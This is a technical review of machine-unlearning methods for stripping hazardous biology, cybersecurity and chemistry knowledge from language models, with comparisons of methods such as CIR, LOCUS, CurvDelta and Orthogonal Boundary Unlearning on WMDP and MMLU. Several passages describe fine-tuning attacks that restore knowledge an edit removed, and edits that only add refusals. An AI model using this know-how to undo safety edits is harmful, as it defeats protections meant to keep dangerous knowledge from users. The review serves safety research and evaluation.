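Large entries of S correspond to combinations of patterns that training on the toxic comments changed a lot. Gao and colleagues treat these combinations as undesired knowledge. They zero out every entry below a fixed fraction of the largest one and convert the rest back into a filtered vector. They then subtract a multiple of that vector from θ₀ + τ_aux to get the edited model.

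The singular values barely affect this choice. SVD supplies the coordinates, and the toxic data determines which entries are large. The method also assumes that small changes are general and large ones are undesired, but a shift toward the style of online comments could easily be large.

Gao and colleagues remove one ingredient at a time to see which ones help. The results are for OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and all use the same multiple.

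| Method | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.5% | 12.52 |
| Plain subtraction | 1.0% | 16.65 |
| SVD filter only | 1.5% | 16.60 |
| Auxiliary vector only | 1.0% | 12.68 |
| Both (Ethos) | 0.0% | 12.59 |

Nearly all the improvement in perplexity comes from the auxiliary vector. The SVD filter alone does about as well as plain subtraction, and adding it to the auxiliary vector lowers perplexity by a further 0.09. The filter also made little difference in edits to Alpaca-7B, a chatbot based on Llama 2. At the better setting, 5 percent of the chatbot's responses to 200 prompts were toxic with the filter and 6 percent without it, a difference of two responses.

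The auxiliary vector probably helps because it cancels what the two sets of comments have in common. If both vectors contain the same shift toward the style of online comments, adding one and subtracting the other leaves mainly the difference between polite and toxic. Gao and colleagues explain their experiments on social bias in a similar way. A stereotyped sentence about women drivers and the same sentence about men differ by only one word, so most of their effect cancels. For virology, the equivalent would be text as close to the forget set as possible without the hazardous content, perhaps immunology papers. How closely this text matches the forget set would probably matter more than the choice of spectrum.

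### Keeping what different runs agree on

The vector also depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model. *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2025) found that changing settings such as the learning rate could shift accuracy on the material to be forgotten by up to 15 percentage points. Settings that made the model forget more also tended to damage more of what it should keep.

One remedy is to fine-tune 10 to 30 copies of the model with different settings and compare the signs of the resulting task vectors. The method averages the entries that have the same sign in every vector and sets the rest to zero. For example, the vectors (0.4, −0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, −0.3, 0.4) combine to (0.5, 0, 0.3). Only 5 to 10 percent of the entries are kept, but that is still far more than the 0.2 percent or so expected by chance from ten unrelated vectors.

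Kim and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on 12 image datasets, and the technique needs no retain set. It probably removes noise from individual runs. But the copies all train on the same forget set, so they should also agree on anything general they learn from it. If all the copies learn the layout of a virology paper, that layout passes the test along with the virology.

### Training the vector to interfere less

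Instead of cleaning up a vector afterward, a developer can restrict it during fine-tuning. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, penalize changes that would alter the model's outputs on other tasks. They simplify the model by treating its output as a linear function of small weight changes. Adding or subtracting a vector τ then changes the outputs on another task's data by an average squared amount proportional to

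$$\tau^{\top}G\,\tau,\qquad G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}J_n^{\top}J_n$$

where J_n records how the output for example n responds to each weight. G is a form of curvature, and the team approximates it with K-FAC, as Merullo and colleagues did for their edit. Fine-tuning minimizes the usual loss plus a multiple of this penalty. Once someone has computed the two small K-FAC matrices for each layer, the developer no longer needs the other task's data, and matrices from many tasks can be merged into one set.

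This addresses the weakness of judging interference by angles. In the two-weight example, G averages over both inputs of the control task, including the one the model already had right. G is then the identity matrix, so a change along (1, −1) is penalized as much as one along (1, 1).

Porrello and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for both adding and subtracting vectors, with little sensitivity to step size. The method protects only abilities represented in the data used to compute G, and this protection is exact only for the linear approximation. As in *CurvDelta*, the fine-tuning data determines what is removed, and curvature only limits side effects.

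### Shared and unique directions

Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, compare several tasks to find the general part of the change made by fine-tuning. They express the task vectors of the fine-tuned copies in a shared set of directions, then measure how strongly each task changed each direction. They classify a direction as common if all the tasks changed it about equally, and as unique if a few tasks dominate it.

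In one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the 10 percent of directions used most unevenly across tasks accounted for 53 percent of the total size of the changes from fine-tuning. In a layer of an image model, the figure was 77 percent. So much of what fine-tuning changes can be specific to a few tasks, at least in these layers.

Wang and colleagues use the split to merge models. They merge the common parts using an existing method and add the unique parts separately. This improved results for 42 of 44 combinations of model and merging method. With plain task arithmetic as the existing method, a merged CLIP model rose from 71.8 to 85.0 percent of the performance of separate fine-tuned models, but Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 93.7 to 94.1 percent. Zheng and Wang's Fourier filter, which removes low frequencies from task vectors, also improved merging.

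One could try subtracting only the unique part of a forget vector, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They also caution that "unique" directions don't necessarily encode features exclusive to one task. Which directions count as unique depends on the other tasks in the comparison. If virology were compared with mathematics and programming, nearly everything biological would look unique to virology, and subtracting it would remove much ordinary biology. Adding immunology and genetics to the comparison would move much of that biology into the common part.

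### Fitting a forget vector inside a joint change

All these methods need a vector from fine-tuning on the forget set. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, start instead from a model that learned the forget and retain material together, and try to work out which part of the combined change to subtract. They run both sets through the model and find, for each layer, a few directions typical of the forget inputs and a few typical of the retain inputs. They then fit a forget vector τ_F confined to the forget directions:

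$$\min_{\tau_F}\;\|(\tau_m-\tau_F)P_F\|^2+\lambda\|\tau_F P_R\|^2+\gamma\|\tau_F\|^2$$

Here τ_m is the combined change, and P_F and P_R pick out the forget and retain directions. The first term makes the remaining change respond weakly to forget inputs, the second limits the effect on retain inputs, and the third keeps the correction small.

When there is one forget direction and one retain direction, with a cosine of c between them and γ = 0, the best correction removes a fraction 1/(1 + λc²) of the layer's learned response along the forget direction. With λ = 10, it removes 91 percent when c = 0.1 and 11 percent when c = 0.9. The method therefore leaves heavily shared directions mostly in place. Tang and colleagues report that the term protecting retain inputs accounts for nearly all the gain over simply deleting the forget directions.

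Lizzo and Heck's method, UNLEARN, is a stricter version of this. It subtracts the overlap with the retain directions from the forget directions before using them. For example, a forget direction of (1, 0) and a retain direction of (0.6, 0.8) would leave (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to the retain direction. As with *EASE*, whatever the two subjects share stays in the model.

Tang's team tested Unmerge mainly on image classifiers that had to forget whole classes. They scored it by how closely the resulting model's accuracy on forgotten, retained and new images matched a retrained model's. Unmerge scored up to about 24 percent better than a baseline with similar running time, and up to about 18 percent better than stronger baselines that took five times as long. A preliminary study applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B.

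The method failed when the forget set was a random selection of training examples. Such examples have no directions of their own, because the retain set contains others like them. A developer could measure this overlap before making any edit and learn whether a request is likely to fail. A scientific field presumably falls between a class of images and a random selection, because its vocabulary is distinctive but much of its reasoning is shared with other fields.

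### Recent changes and older knowledge

If a developer fine-tunes a model on virology and keeps the task vector, subtracting it from the fine-tuned model with α = 1 restores the original weights exactly. The developer has no such vector for virology learned in pretraining. The model learned it alongside everything else, and any checkpoint from before it was trained on text about viruses would also lack most of its other abilities. The developer has to fine-tune the model on more virology and hope that subtracting the resulting vector also removes what the model learned in pretraining.

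Ilharco and colleagues found that subtracting a task vector did more damage on tasks that fine-tuning had improved more. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss on a task is (w − 3)². If w starts at 2, fine-tuning moves it to 3, and subtracting that change from the original weight gives w = 1 and raises the loss from 1 to 4. If w starts at 2.9, the task vector is only 0.1, and subtracting it raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.04. Reaching w = 1 would take α = 19, which would also multiply every other change in the vector by 19. An expert model is like the second case because it has little left to learn, yet its knowledge is the most worth removing. The same effect may also explain the poor result for celebrities, since fine-tuning had improved CLIP's recognition of them only slightly.

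The best evidence that subtraction can remove what a model learned in pretraining comes from memorized text. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B on passages from its own training data and subtracted the resulting change in weights. The share of passages whose next 50 tokens the model reproduced exactly fell from 44.7 to 3.8 percent, while perplexity rose from 11.3 to 11.8. GPT-2 1.5B, which never trained on that dataset, reproduced 1.9 percent. Ethos did no better than plain subtraction, with 4.4 percent at almost the same perplexity. Facts about viruses may be harder to remove than memorized passages, because a model can express a fact in many ways but a passage has only one correct continuation. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning and subtracting did not remove all of the broader harmful knowledge in language models.

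When a model already shows a behavior strongly, Ilharco and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a copy to do worse at the task, then adding part of that change to the original. In their image experiments, this gave a better balance between forgetting the task and keeping ImageNet accuracy than subtracting an ordinary task vector.

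## Tests on hazardous knowledge

Training a model to do worse on hazardous questions also makes it worse at many other things. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) applied gradient ascent to the language model Qwen3-8B, and its score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.8 to 38.9 percent. At about that level of forgetting, its MMLU score had fallen from 67.4 to 56.8 percent and its perplexity had risen from 8.4 to 14.9.

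Several newer methods try to limit this damage by basing their weight changes on directions inside the model that belong to the hazardous topic, or on directions that everything else depends on. These methods come closest to testing whether a spectrum can help remove a dangerous subject.

### Why forgetting one fact damages others

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, trace the damage to the way training computes a weight change. For a single token, the change to a weight matrix is

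$$\Delta W=-\eta\,g\,a^{\top}$$

where a is the list of activations entering the matrix, g is the gradient at its output and η is the step size. This changes the matrix's output for any other input a′ by −ηg(a·a′), so the effect spreads to every input that resembles a.

Suppose an activation has two parts, one recording that a sentence is about a capital city and the other recording the country. If the activation is a = (10, 1) for a sentence about France and a′ = (10, 0) for one about Spain, then a·a is 101 and a·a′ is 100. An update aimed at France therefore changes the output for Spain 99 percent as much as the output for France.

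Sondej and Yang found something similar in a small Llama model when they compared the weight changes that would make it forget various facts. The change for "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only 0.54 with the change for the German version of the Paris sentence and 0.04 with the change for the Portuguese version. An ordinary unlearning update can therefore damage a different fact while leaving the target fact intact in another language.

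Their remedy, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), deletes the shared part before computing the update. In the example, the activations for France become (0, 1). The update then changes the output for France but not for Spain, although the step must be about 100 times as large to have the same effect on France.

In a real model nobody knows in advance which part is shared, so CIR estimates it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. CIR subtracts the average direction and the 24 strongest components from the activations, and the average direction and the 36 strongest components from the gradients. Any number of components from 12 to 48 worked about equally well.

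Merullo and colleagues also built their ranking from activations and gradients, but they deleted the existing weights at its low end. CIR keeps those weights and adds its changes at the low end.

### What CIR removes

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B, using 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP that the model could answer better than chance. They had GPT-4.1 write short sentences stating the fact behind each question, and used three for each question as the forget set. The retain set was ordinary web pages about biology or computing. The training objective pushes the outputs of some feed-forward layers away from their original values when the model reads a sentence from the forget set.

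Unlearning with CIR stopped once the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1 percent. The model was then attacked by fine-tuning it for 100 passes on 80 percent of the facts, and its accuracy was measured on the other 20 percent. In biology, CIR reduced accuracy after this attack 80 times as much as the best earlier method did, and in cybersecurity it did so 30 times as much. The earlier methods were allowed a 3 percent rise in loss, because under the 0.1 percent limit none of them lowered accuracy by more than one point.

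Ratios like these can exaggerate a result. If an earlier method lowers accuracy by half a percentage point and CIR lowers it by 40 points, the ratio is 80, but it would be 40 if the earlier method had lowered accuracy by one point. The test was also small. Sondej and Yang reserved 112 biology questions for their final results, and the 20 percent not used in the attack would come to about 22, so each question changes accuracy by more than four points.

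Their tuning runs show more clearly what the spectral step contributes. They started from Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that also pushes internal states away from their original values. With changes to layers 6 to 12, cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was 57.2 percent for Circuit Breakers alone and 43.7 percent with the shared components removed. A better training objective lowered it further, to 37.4 percent. All three runs had the same limit on general damage, so removing the shared components does seem to help, although the runs used only about 40 questions.

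The objective also affected what kind of knowledge the model lost. An objective that directly lowered the score of the correct answer stopped the model from producing it, but the model could still pick it out in a multiple-choice question. Objectives that disrupted the model's internal states affected both abilities.

Sondej and Yang also found that side effects were linked to less durable forgetting. Across 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning reversed the forgetting that occurred after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 percent, but not the forgetting that occurred before that point. They suggest that an imprecise update breaks general concepts that the hazardous facts depend on. Because the attacker's training data also uses those concepts, fine-tuning would repair them and so restore the facts.

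CIR works best when it computes the shared components from the forget set itself, but it then preserves whatever the hazardous sentences have in common. If every sentence draws on the same understanding of how viruses replicate, CIR leaves that understanding intact. It is therefore better suited to removing many separate facts than to removing a whole subject. Sondej and Yang estimate that real biological and cyber safety would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and they point out that existing collections of hazardous text are mostly benign.

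### Comparing dangerous questions with harmless ones

Das and Roy's method, LOCUS, tries to locate hazardous knowledge inside a model. It pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, with similar structure and difficulty, and compares how the model processes the two. The method depends on three hypotheses: that a small share of the model's components does much of the processing of hazardous questions, that this processing uses a few directions largely separate from those used for general ability, and that an edit can avoid the weight changes that most affect general ability.

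To measure how much each component mattered, researchers replaced its activations on a hazardous question with its activations on a matched harmless question, then checked whether the model's preference for the correct answer weakened. They also made the swap in reverse. The top fifth of components accounted for about 58 percent of the total effect in Qwen3-8B, and for 51 and 47 percent in the smaller models Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Hazardous knowledge is therefore spread unevenly across the network, but about half of the effect lies outside the top fifth.

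Within the chosen components, LOCUS subtracts the harmless activations from the hazardous ones and finds the main directions of the differences. It removes from these any part that general text also uses, which leaves a set of directions Q, and edits each weight matrix by

$$W_{\text{new}}=W\left(I-\lambda QQ^{\top}\right)$$

where λ sets the strength of the edit. With λ = 1, the matrix stops responding to those directions altogether. About eight directions per matrix were enough for most of the effect. LOCUS then trains the model further to forget, changing only about 1 percent of the weights in the chosen components and avoiding directions to which the loss on retained text is sensitive.

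The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. In the last two columns, an attacker fine-tunes the edited model on 100 biology questions.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Perplexity | Biology after 25 steps | Biology after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 64.8% | 67.4% | 8.42 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 56.8% | 14.85 | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 60.2% | 11.20 | 58.2% | 64.1% |
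| Representation-based | 42.3% | 62.5% | 9.85 | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 64.9% | 8.91 | 44.5% | 58.4% |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained text, and the representation-based method disrupts the model's internal states. LOCUS removes about as much knowledge as gradient ascent but lowers the MMLU score by roughly a quarter as much. Its advantage in removing knowledge is too small to mean much. The test used about 255 questions, a fifth of WMDP's biology set, so the random choice of questions could easily move a score by three points.

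The paper's overall utility scores are less reliable than its results on individual benchmarks. It gives gradient ascent a score of 87.4 percent, described as the average share of performance kept on five benchmarks, but the model kept at most 86 percent on each of the five.

The forgetting was slower to reverse with LOCUS than with gradient ascent, but it wasn't permanent. After 100 steps, the LOCUS model had regained about three-quarters of its lost accuracy, and the gradient-ascent model had regained nearly all of it. Some evidence suggests that LOCUS changes more than the final answer. A simple classifier could predict the correct answer from the original model's internal states, with accuracy rising through the network to just over 76 percent in the late layers. In the middle layers, its accuracy was about 68 percent after gradient ascent and 31.5 percent after LOCUS, compared with 25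 percent for guessing.

### How separate the hazardous directions are

Das and Roy measure the overlap between two sets of directions by

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where r is the number of hazardous directions and the θ_i are the angles between the two sets. The measure is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when one set contains the other. It uses the same squared cosines as the minimum cost of erasure that Cai and colleagues derived for simpler models.

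The overlap between hazardous directions and those used for general text was between 0.19 and 0.32, depending on the model and subject. The overlap between two hazardous subjects, such as biology and chemistry, was 0.08 to 0.10. Das and Roy describe the hazardous subjects as substantially, though not perfectly, separable. However, all these overlaps are more than ten times what chance would produce. Two random sets of 16 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have an average overlap of 0.004, and the chance figure for general text, which has at most 64 directions, is no more than 0.016. The subjects therefore share structure, though perhaps not enough to prevent a useful edit.

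The models' test scores support the same conclusion. Removing biology from Qwen3-8B lowered its biology score by 27 points, but its cybersecurity score by only 0.5 and its chemistry score by only 0.6. Removing cybersecurity or chemistry was equally selective, as were the edits to the other two models. This selectivity is also evidence against the idea that the differences between hazardous and harmless questions mostly reflect danger in general. If they did, removing the differences found for biology should have affected the other two subjects as well.

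Even so, the low overlap is partly due to the method. Subtracting a harmless biology question from a hazardous one cancels much of the biology they share. The remaining directions describe how the two questions differ, so they should overlap less with general knowledge than the hazardous question does. Das and Roy did not report how well the edited models answer the harmless questions, which would have shown whether the edit also preserves the shared biology.

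Their comparisons also suggest that choosing the right components matters more than protecting general directions. Skipping the search for important components hurt results the most in all three models. At about 43 percent accuracy on WMDP, protecting the directions used by general text raised retained utility only from 94.8 to 95.7 percent, though the gain grew with stronger edits.

### An edit without training

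Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, offers the simplest test of removal by subspace, because one version of the method needs no training at all. It runs hazardous passages through the model and finds the main directions of the activations entering a weight matrix. It does the same with harmless questions from neighboring subjects. The edit is

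$$W_{\text{new}}=W-W\,P_f\,P_{\perp}$$

where P_f keeps only the hazardous directions and P_⊥ removes the harmless ones. Any input made up entirely of harmless directions passes through the matrix unchanged.

Suppose each kind of material has one direction, and the cosine of the angle between the two directions is c. The edit then removes a fraction 1 − c² of the matrix's response to the hazardous direction, which is only 19 percent when c = 0.9. Like *EASE*, the edit spares what the two kinds of material share.

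Ronchetti edited attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers of four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. A threshold set how much of the variation in the activations the chosen directions had to cover. The forget set was 800 passages from WMDP's cybersecurity corpus. The harmless questions came from ConceptGuard, a benchmark that pairs hazardous questions with legitimate ones on the same subject. The table shows the results for Granite-4.2-3B.

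| Share of harmless variation protected | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38.4% | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 36.0% | 47.9% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 31.5% | 41.1% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 28.7% | 35.0% | 99.4% |

The hazardous score and the general score fall together. Guessing would score 25 percent on either test. The strongest edit left 28 percent of the model's margin above that level in cybersecurity and 36 percent in MMLU, while the weakest left 82 and 84 percent. This is close to the steady tradeoff one would expect if the chosen directions did not separate the subject from general ability. Ronchetti reports the same pattern wherever the hazardous score dropped substantially. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, cybersecurity fell from 41.1 to 35.0 percent and MMLU from 57.1 to 49.6.

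Before editing the model, Ronchetti checked whether protecting the harmless directions would leave enough room to change it. In the layers chosen for editing, an average of 8 percent of the dimensions held 95 percent of the variation on 100 harmless questions, which left 92 percent free. Editing the free dimensions helps only if they contain the hazardous knowledge. Passages about hacking are mostly ordinary technical English, so much of their variation probably lies in the protected 8 percent. The protected share also depends on the number of questions. In a different set of activations, it rose from 4 percent of the dimensions with 10 questions to 27 percent with 500.

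The other version of the method fine-tunes the model to predict hazardous passages badly, while blocking any change along the harmless directions. After this fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B answered 3.9 percent of ConceptGuard's hazardous questions, down from 22.5 percent, but its WMDP score fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 percent. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly makes the model refuse and leaves the underlying facts in place. SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused before the edit, did not learn to refuse. The training-free edit sometimes made refusals less common. Gemma, for example, answered 41 percent of hazardous questions after that edit, up from 31 percent.

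Ronchetti also reports that neither version showed any recovery over 100 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text. This test used Qwen3.5-4B, whose WMDP score had fallen by only about one point, or some 20 questions out of 1,987, a narrow margin that Ronchetti acknowledges. Because the model had so little to regain, the test provides almost no evidence about durability.

### Protecting flat directions

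*CurvDelta* chooses what to protect by curvature. Before unlearning begins, it uses K-FAC on the retain set to find the input and output patterns that matter most to the model's predictions there. During training it removes those patterns from both sides of every weight change:

$$\Delta W=P_{\text{out}}\,\delta\,P_{\text{in}}$$

Here δ is the change computed from the unlearning objective, and the two matrices P remove the protected patterns from it. In the earlier 2-by-2 example of K-FAC, protecting the stronger pattern on each side would leave only the coefficient with a curvature mass of 1 free to change.

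One test, TOFU, used facts about invented authors, and the other, MUSE, used real books that the model had memorized, so neither used hazardous data. When Llama 3.1 8B had to forget a tenth of the authors in TOFU, its average probability of giving an answer it was meant to forget fell from 99.2 to 6.5 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for a model that had never seen those authors. Llama's score on everything else stayed at about 63. When the researchers instead confined the changes to random directions or to directions of high curvature, the model forgot less and lost more general ability at the largest step size. This is good evidence that choosing directions by their curvature helps beyond the effect of limiting their number.

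The books were harder. The table gives scores for Llama 2 7B under two training objectives, gradient difference and the gentler SimNPO. Higher scores mean the output is closer to the correct text or answer.

| Model | Recitation of forgotten books | Facts from forgotten books | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 46.6 | 69.1 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.2 | 29.5 | 68.6 |
| CurvDelta, gradient difference | 0.5 | 39.7 | 65.5 |
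| CurvDelta, SimNPO | 11.6 | 32.1 | 55.8 |

Gradient difference almost completely stopped the model from reciting the books but left most of its knowledge of them intact. SimNPO also removed most of that knowledge, but the model's score on facts it was meant to retain fell by about a fifth. Suppressing text is therefore a different task from removing knowledge, even when the text and the knowledge come from the same books.

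The paper also proves an upper limit on how far the model's predictions on retained data can drift, assuming that the changes are small and K-FAC is accurate. In practice the limit does not hold. In one typical run with a low-rank version of the method, the limit was about 0.00000001 and the measured drift was 0.013, about a million times as much. The limit and the measured drift do rise and fall together, so the theory is useful for comparing settings but not for guaranteeing that retained knowledge is safe. *CurvDelta* does not test whether an attacker could restore the forgotten material.

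Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, replace the choice between protecting and deleting a direction with a sliding scale. They estimate the part of a weight matrix that belongs to a concept as

$$W^{+}=W\,\Sigma^{+}\left(\Sigma^{+}+\Sigma^{-}\right)^{\dagger}$$

where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ measure how strongly the target examples and all other examples use each direction, and † denotes a generalized inverse. Subtracting W⁺ removes the concept in a single step. If the target examples account for 90 percent of the activity along a direction, the edit removes 90 percent of the matrix's response to it.

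Kwon and colleagues mainly illustrate their method by removing single classes, such as cats, from an image classifier while largely preserving its accuracy on the other nine. They also extend it to language models. For a subject such as virology, the effect of the edit would depend heavily on the amount of comparison text. If virology and the comparison text use a direction equally, the edit cuts the response to it by half. Doubling the amount of comparison text would reduce that cut from a half to a third, with no change in the model.

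### Where the useful directions come from

Each of these methods runs text through the model and uses the resulting activations or gradients to determine what to change and what to protect, so none of them identifies a hazardous topic from the weights alone.

| Method | Changes follow from | Protected directions come from |
|---|---|---|
| CIR | Sentences stating hazardous facts | What those sentences have in common |
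| LOCUS | Differences between hazardous and harmless questions | General text |
| Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning | Hazardous passages | Harmless questions on related subjects |
| CurvDelta | The forget set | Curvature on the retain set |
| AI Engram | The target's share of activity | The share of all other examples |

Other methods follow the same pattern. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* relies on gradients from both forget and retain data. Das and Roy also describe a method that builds its subspace from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features. These features also come from activations, and someone still has to identify the hazardous ones.

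The spectrum reduces thousands of directions to a manageable number, but the examples determine whether those directions describe virology, dangerous virology or the style of a virology paper. A developer who wants to keep vaccine research therefore has to include it among the examples to keep, along with every other neighboring field that matters.

How close those examples are to the hazardous material seems to matter as much as how many there are. Ronchetti's edit protected harmless questions on related subjects but lowered the model's MMLU score, probably because the hazardous passages also contained general patterns that the harmless questions seldom used. LOCUS protected general text and did much better on MMLU, but its only direct protection for neighboring science was the subtraction of each harmless twin. A sensible next experiment would protect both general text and neighboring science.

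### Whether the tests would reveal lost science

An edit that removed immunology along with virology could still look successful by most of these measures. MMLU's overall score can hide large losses in individual subjects, as the earlier results for Zephyr-7B showed. The 2.5-point drop that LOCUS caused in Qwen3-8B could come from slight damage in every subject or the total loss of three.

Sondej and Yang's limit on general damage sounds much stricter, but it has the same weakness. It allows average loss to rise by 0.1 percent, which would happen if the loss doubled on one typical token in a thousand and stayed the same on the rest. Virology probably makes up less than a thousandth of Wikipedia. Training on retained biology pages should give CIR some protection, but Sondej and Yang did not test whether the model could still answer questions about ordinary biology.

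Ronchetti did test neighboring subjects, using 519 harmless questions from ConceptGuard, but counted only whether the model answered them, not whether the answers were right. That measure can miss a large loss of knowledge. After the fine-tuned version of the edit, Granite still answered 99.8 percent of the harmless questions, although its MMLU score had fallen from 52.4 to 32.3 percent.

WMDP has the opposite problem, because it can count the loss of legitimate knowledge as a success. One of its cybersecurity questions is about "max_len", a setting in LibFuzzer, which programmers use to find bugs in their own software. The correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. A model that loses this knowledge gets a better unlearning score but becomes slightly less useful to anyone testing software. This answer was also among those that came back most readily after Sondej and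 Yang's attack, perhaps because the setting's name makes it easy to guess.

The best evidence of selectivity is the LOCUS test across biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which shows that a model can lose much of its score in one field and keep its scores in the others. But chemistry and cybersecurity are fairly distant from virology, and a hospital or vaccine laboratory would care more about whether the model keeps its knowledge of immunology, genetics and routine virus handling.

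A better test would ask hazardous and legitimate questions about the same narrow field and mark the answers to both for correctness. ConceptGuard already has suitable pairs of questions and would mainly need reliable answers to the legitimate ones. The test would also need to be large, because a model whose true accuracy is 70 percent will often score five points too high or too low by chance on 100 questions. With 1,000 questions, the typical error is about one and a half points. Researchers could then plot the two scores against each other as the edit gets stronger. If the hazardous score fell well before the legitimate one, the edit would have separated hazardous from legitimate knowledge within that field.

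## How removal fails: damage to other abilities and knowledge that returns

An edit can fail by damaging abilities the model should keep, or by removing knowledge that later comes back. Tests run right after an edit can reveal the damage, but checking whether the knowledge stays gone requires training the model further.

### Six models with different amounts of overlap

Researchers have long assumed that entanglement causes collateral damage, but this is hard to test because a subject that overlaps heavily with the retained material may also be hard to remove for other reasons. Earlier studies compared different data or unlearning methods, while *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept both fixed and varied the model.

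The experiment compared six language models, each with 254 million parameters and trained on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, 3.7 percent of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" group, and the rest were the retain set. The models differed in how much of their training used a method that confines a chosen subject to a small part of the network: none of it, the last 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, or all of it.

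To check that this worked, the team compared the models' internal states on articles from each group. By three measures, the distance between the biology and retained articles grew with the share of special training, with the largest increase between 40 and 60 percent. The distance between the adjacent and retained articles grew only a quarter to a third as much.

The team then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using information about how the model had been trained. The table compares the damage to retained text in the most entangled model and the least entangled ones, after the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. After that rise, a model assigns about a third less probability to the right token in a biology article than before.

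| Method | What it does | Damage in the most entangled model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology, especially on confident predictions, while training on retained text | About 4 times as high |
| Weight divergence | Trains on retained text while pushing all weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times as high |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Steers internal states on biology text toward a random direction and holds them steady on retained text | About 4 times as high |

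The result is clearest for gradient ascent. For weight divergence, the error margins overlap. That method never uses the biology articles, which may be why the way biology is stored matters less. RMU did so little damage in any of the models, about a hundredth as much as weight divergence, that a fourfold difference may not matter much in practice.

The adjacent articles are a harder test because none of the methods trains on them. Gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model. Weight divergence produced the same ordering with small gaps, and RMU produced no clear ordering. These results matter more than the retain-set results to someone who wants to remove virology and keep medicine, because the retain set covers subjects such as history and geography.

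Wybitul and colleagues present entanglement as the counterpart of localization, which concerns where in the network the knowledge is. Earlier controlled experiments on localization had discouraging results. Das and Roy note that, according to work on localized unlearning, editing weights other than those a search method links to some knowledge may also remove it. Wybitul and colleagues' less entangled models are probably more localized as well, because the special training also gathers biology into one part of the network. Their experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of overlap from that of location. They acknowledge that they changed the training procedure, which may have altered more than entanglement.

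The direction of the effect agrees with the geometric limit of Cai and colleagues, in which damage grows with the square of the overlap. The Wikipedia experiment measured distances between groups of internal states instead of angles, so it can't test the formula. But it suggests that training determines much of the damage from an edit, before anyone chooses a spectrum.

### Facts with many connections

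Entanglement also varies within a subject. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) asked whether well-connected facts are harder to remove than isolated ones. They tested four language models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, on facts about the Harry Potter books and about United States senators from 2000 to 2010.

Their measure of connectedness comes from text, not from the models' weights. They drew a graph for each subject, linking people, places and things that appear together in the books or in Wikipedia articles. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 entries and 35,922 links. The score for a question x is

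$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{n}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

where the sum runs over the names in the question, freq(n) is how often a name occurs in it, and hops(n) is the number of links from that name to the nearest central figure. A question that mentions Harry once and a minor character two links away from any central figure once scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

Before unlearning, the models were better at answering questions with high connectivity scores, with correlations between +0.39 and +0.51. One unlearning method, which trains the model to continue Harry Potter prompts with generic text, weakened the correlations to between +0.16 and +0.33. The other, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on retained text, made them negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, between −0.14 and −0.25, so the models then tended to do worse on better-connected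 questions.

Shah and colleagues argue that a well-connected fact shares its weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent on each of those facts changes the same weights and the damage accumulates there. After gradient ascent, the model was also more likely to invent answers to questions with high scores. The effect on recall is modest, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation.

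They also suggest that gradient ascent "more closely resembles genuine erasure", because merely suppressing the output should shrink the correlation toward zero, not reverse it. The evidence for this is weaker. The score depends more on the question than on the fact it asks about, and in one of their examples it ranges from 1.37 to 71.2 across different wordings of the same question. A question full of Harry Potter names also looks more like the forget set, so a model that had learned to avoid such text would do worst on those questions even if its knowledge were intact. Knowledge removed by gradient ascent also tends to return when models are trained further. In Das and Roy's test, a model recovered nearly all of it.

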